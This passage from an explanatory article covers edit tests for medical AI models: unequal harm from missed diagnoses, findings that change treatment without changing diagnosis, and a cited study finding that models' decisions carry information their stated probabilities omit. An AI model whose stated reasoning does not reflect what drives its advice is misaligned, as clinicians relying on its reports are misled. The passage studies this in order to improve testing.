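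Those values differ between diseases as well as between patients. Pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, can look much like a blocked artery on an ECG. De Alencar and colleagues point out that missing pericarditis rarely kills anyone, while missing a blocked artery often does. If an edit moves 10 percentage points of probability from a blocked artery to pericarditis, almost all of the danger comes from the lower probability given to the blocked artery.

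### Whether the model acts on its own probability

All of this assumes that the model's advice follows from its stated probability. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using diagnostic tasks from four areas of medicine. They asked a model for the probability of a disease in one session and for a decision about the same patient in another.

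The main test compares patients to whom the model gave the same probability. Suppose it gave 30% to a hundred patients and chose to treat half of them. If the stated 30% reflects all the information the model has about the disease, the disease should be equally common in both halves. If it is more common among the patients the model chose to treat, the model's decisions contain information missing from its stated probabilities.

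Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions contained information beyond their stated probabilities, though only a little for the strongest models. Editing a finding could therefore change a model's advice without changing the probability it states. A tester who cares about decisions should ask for both the decision and the probability before and after the edit.

### Findings that change the treatment

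Some findings should change what a doctor does without changing the diagnosis. For example, bleeding in the brain last month doesn't affect how likely it is that a patient with a suspected heart attack has a blocked coronary artery, but it means a clot-dissolving drug could be fatal. An allergy can also rule out a drug without changing the diagnosis. In the test by Cho and colleagues, models often failed to adjust the treatment to such findings. An edit test that records only the diagnosis can't detect this failure.

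A finding can also affect both the probability of a disease and the risk of treating it. The woman with the swollen calf had a knee replacement three weeks ago, which makes an embolism more likely and a clot-dissolving drug more dangerous. Deleting the operation from the case should lower a model's probability for embolism, but the model might reasonably become more likely to recommend the drug. The test by Yamin and colleagues doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the value of a treatment depends only on whether the patient has the disease.

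The fact that decides treatment may not be about the patient. De Alencar and colleagues estimate that, after her ECG, the woman in her early forties with pain in both arms has about a 50% chance of a blocked artery. In a hospital that can perform angiography, she should have it immediately. If her notes said that the nearest such hospital was many hours away, the probability would have to reach 75% to justify a clot-dissolving drug, so by that rule she shouldn't get one. Adding that sentence should leave the probability of a blocked artery unchanged, so an edit test should record a shift of zero.
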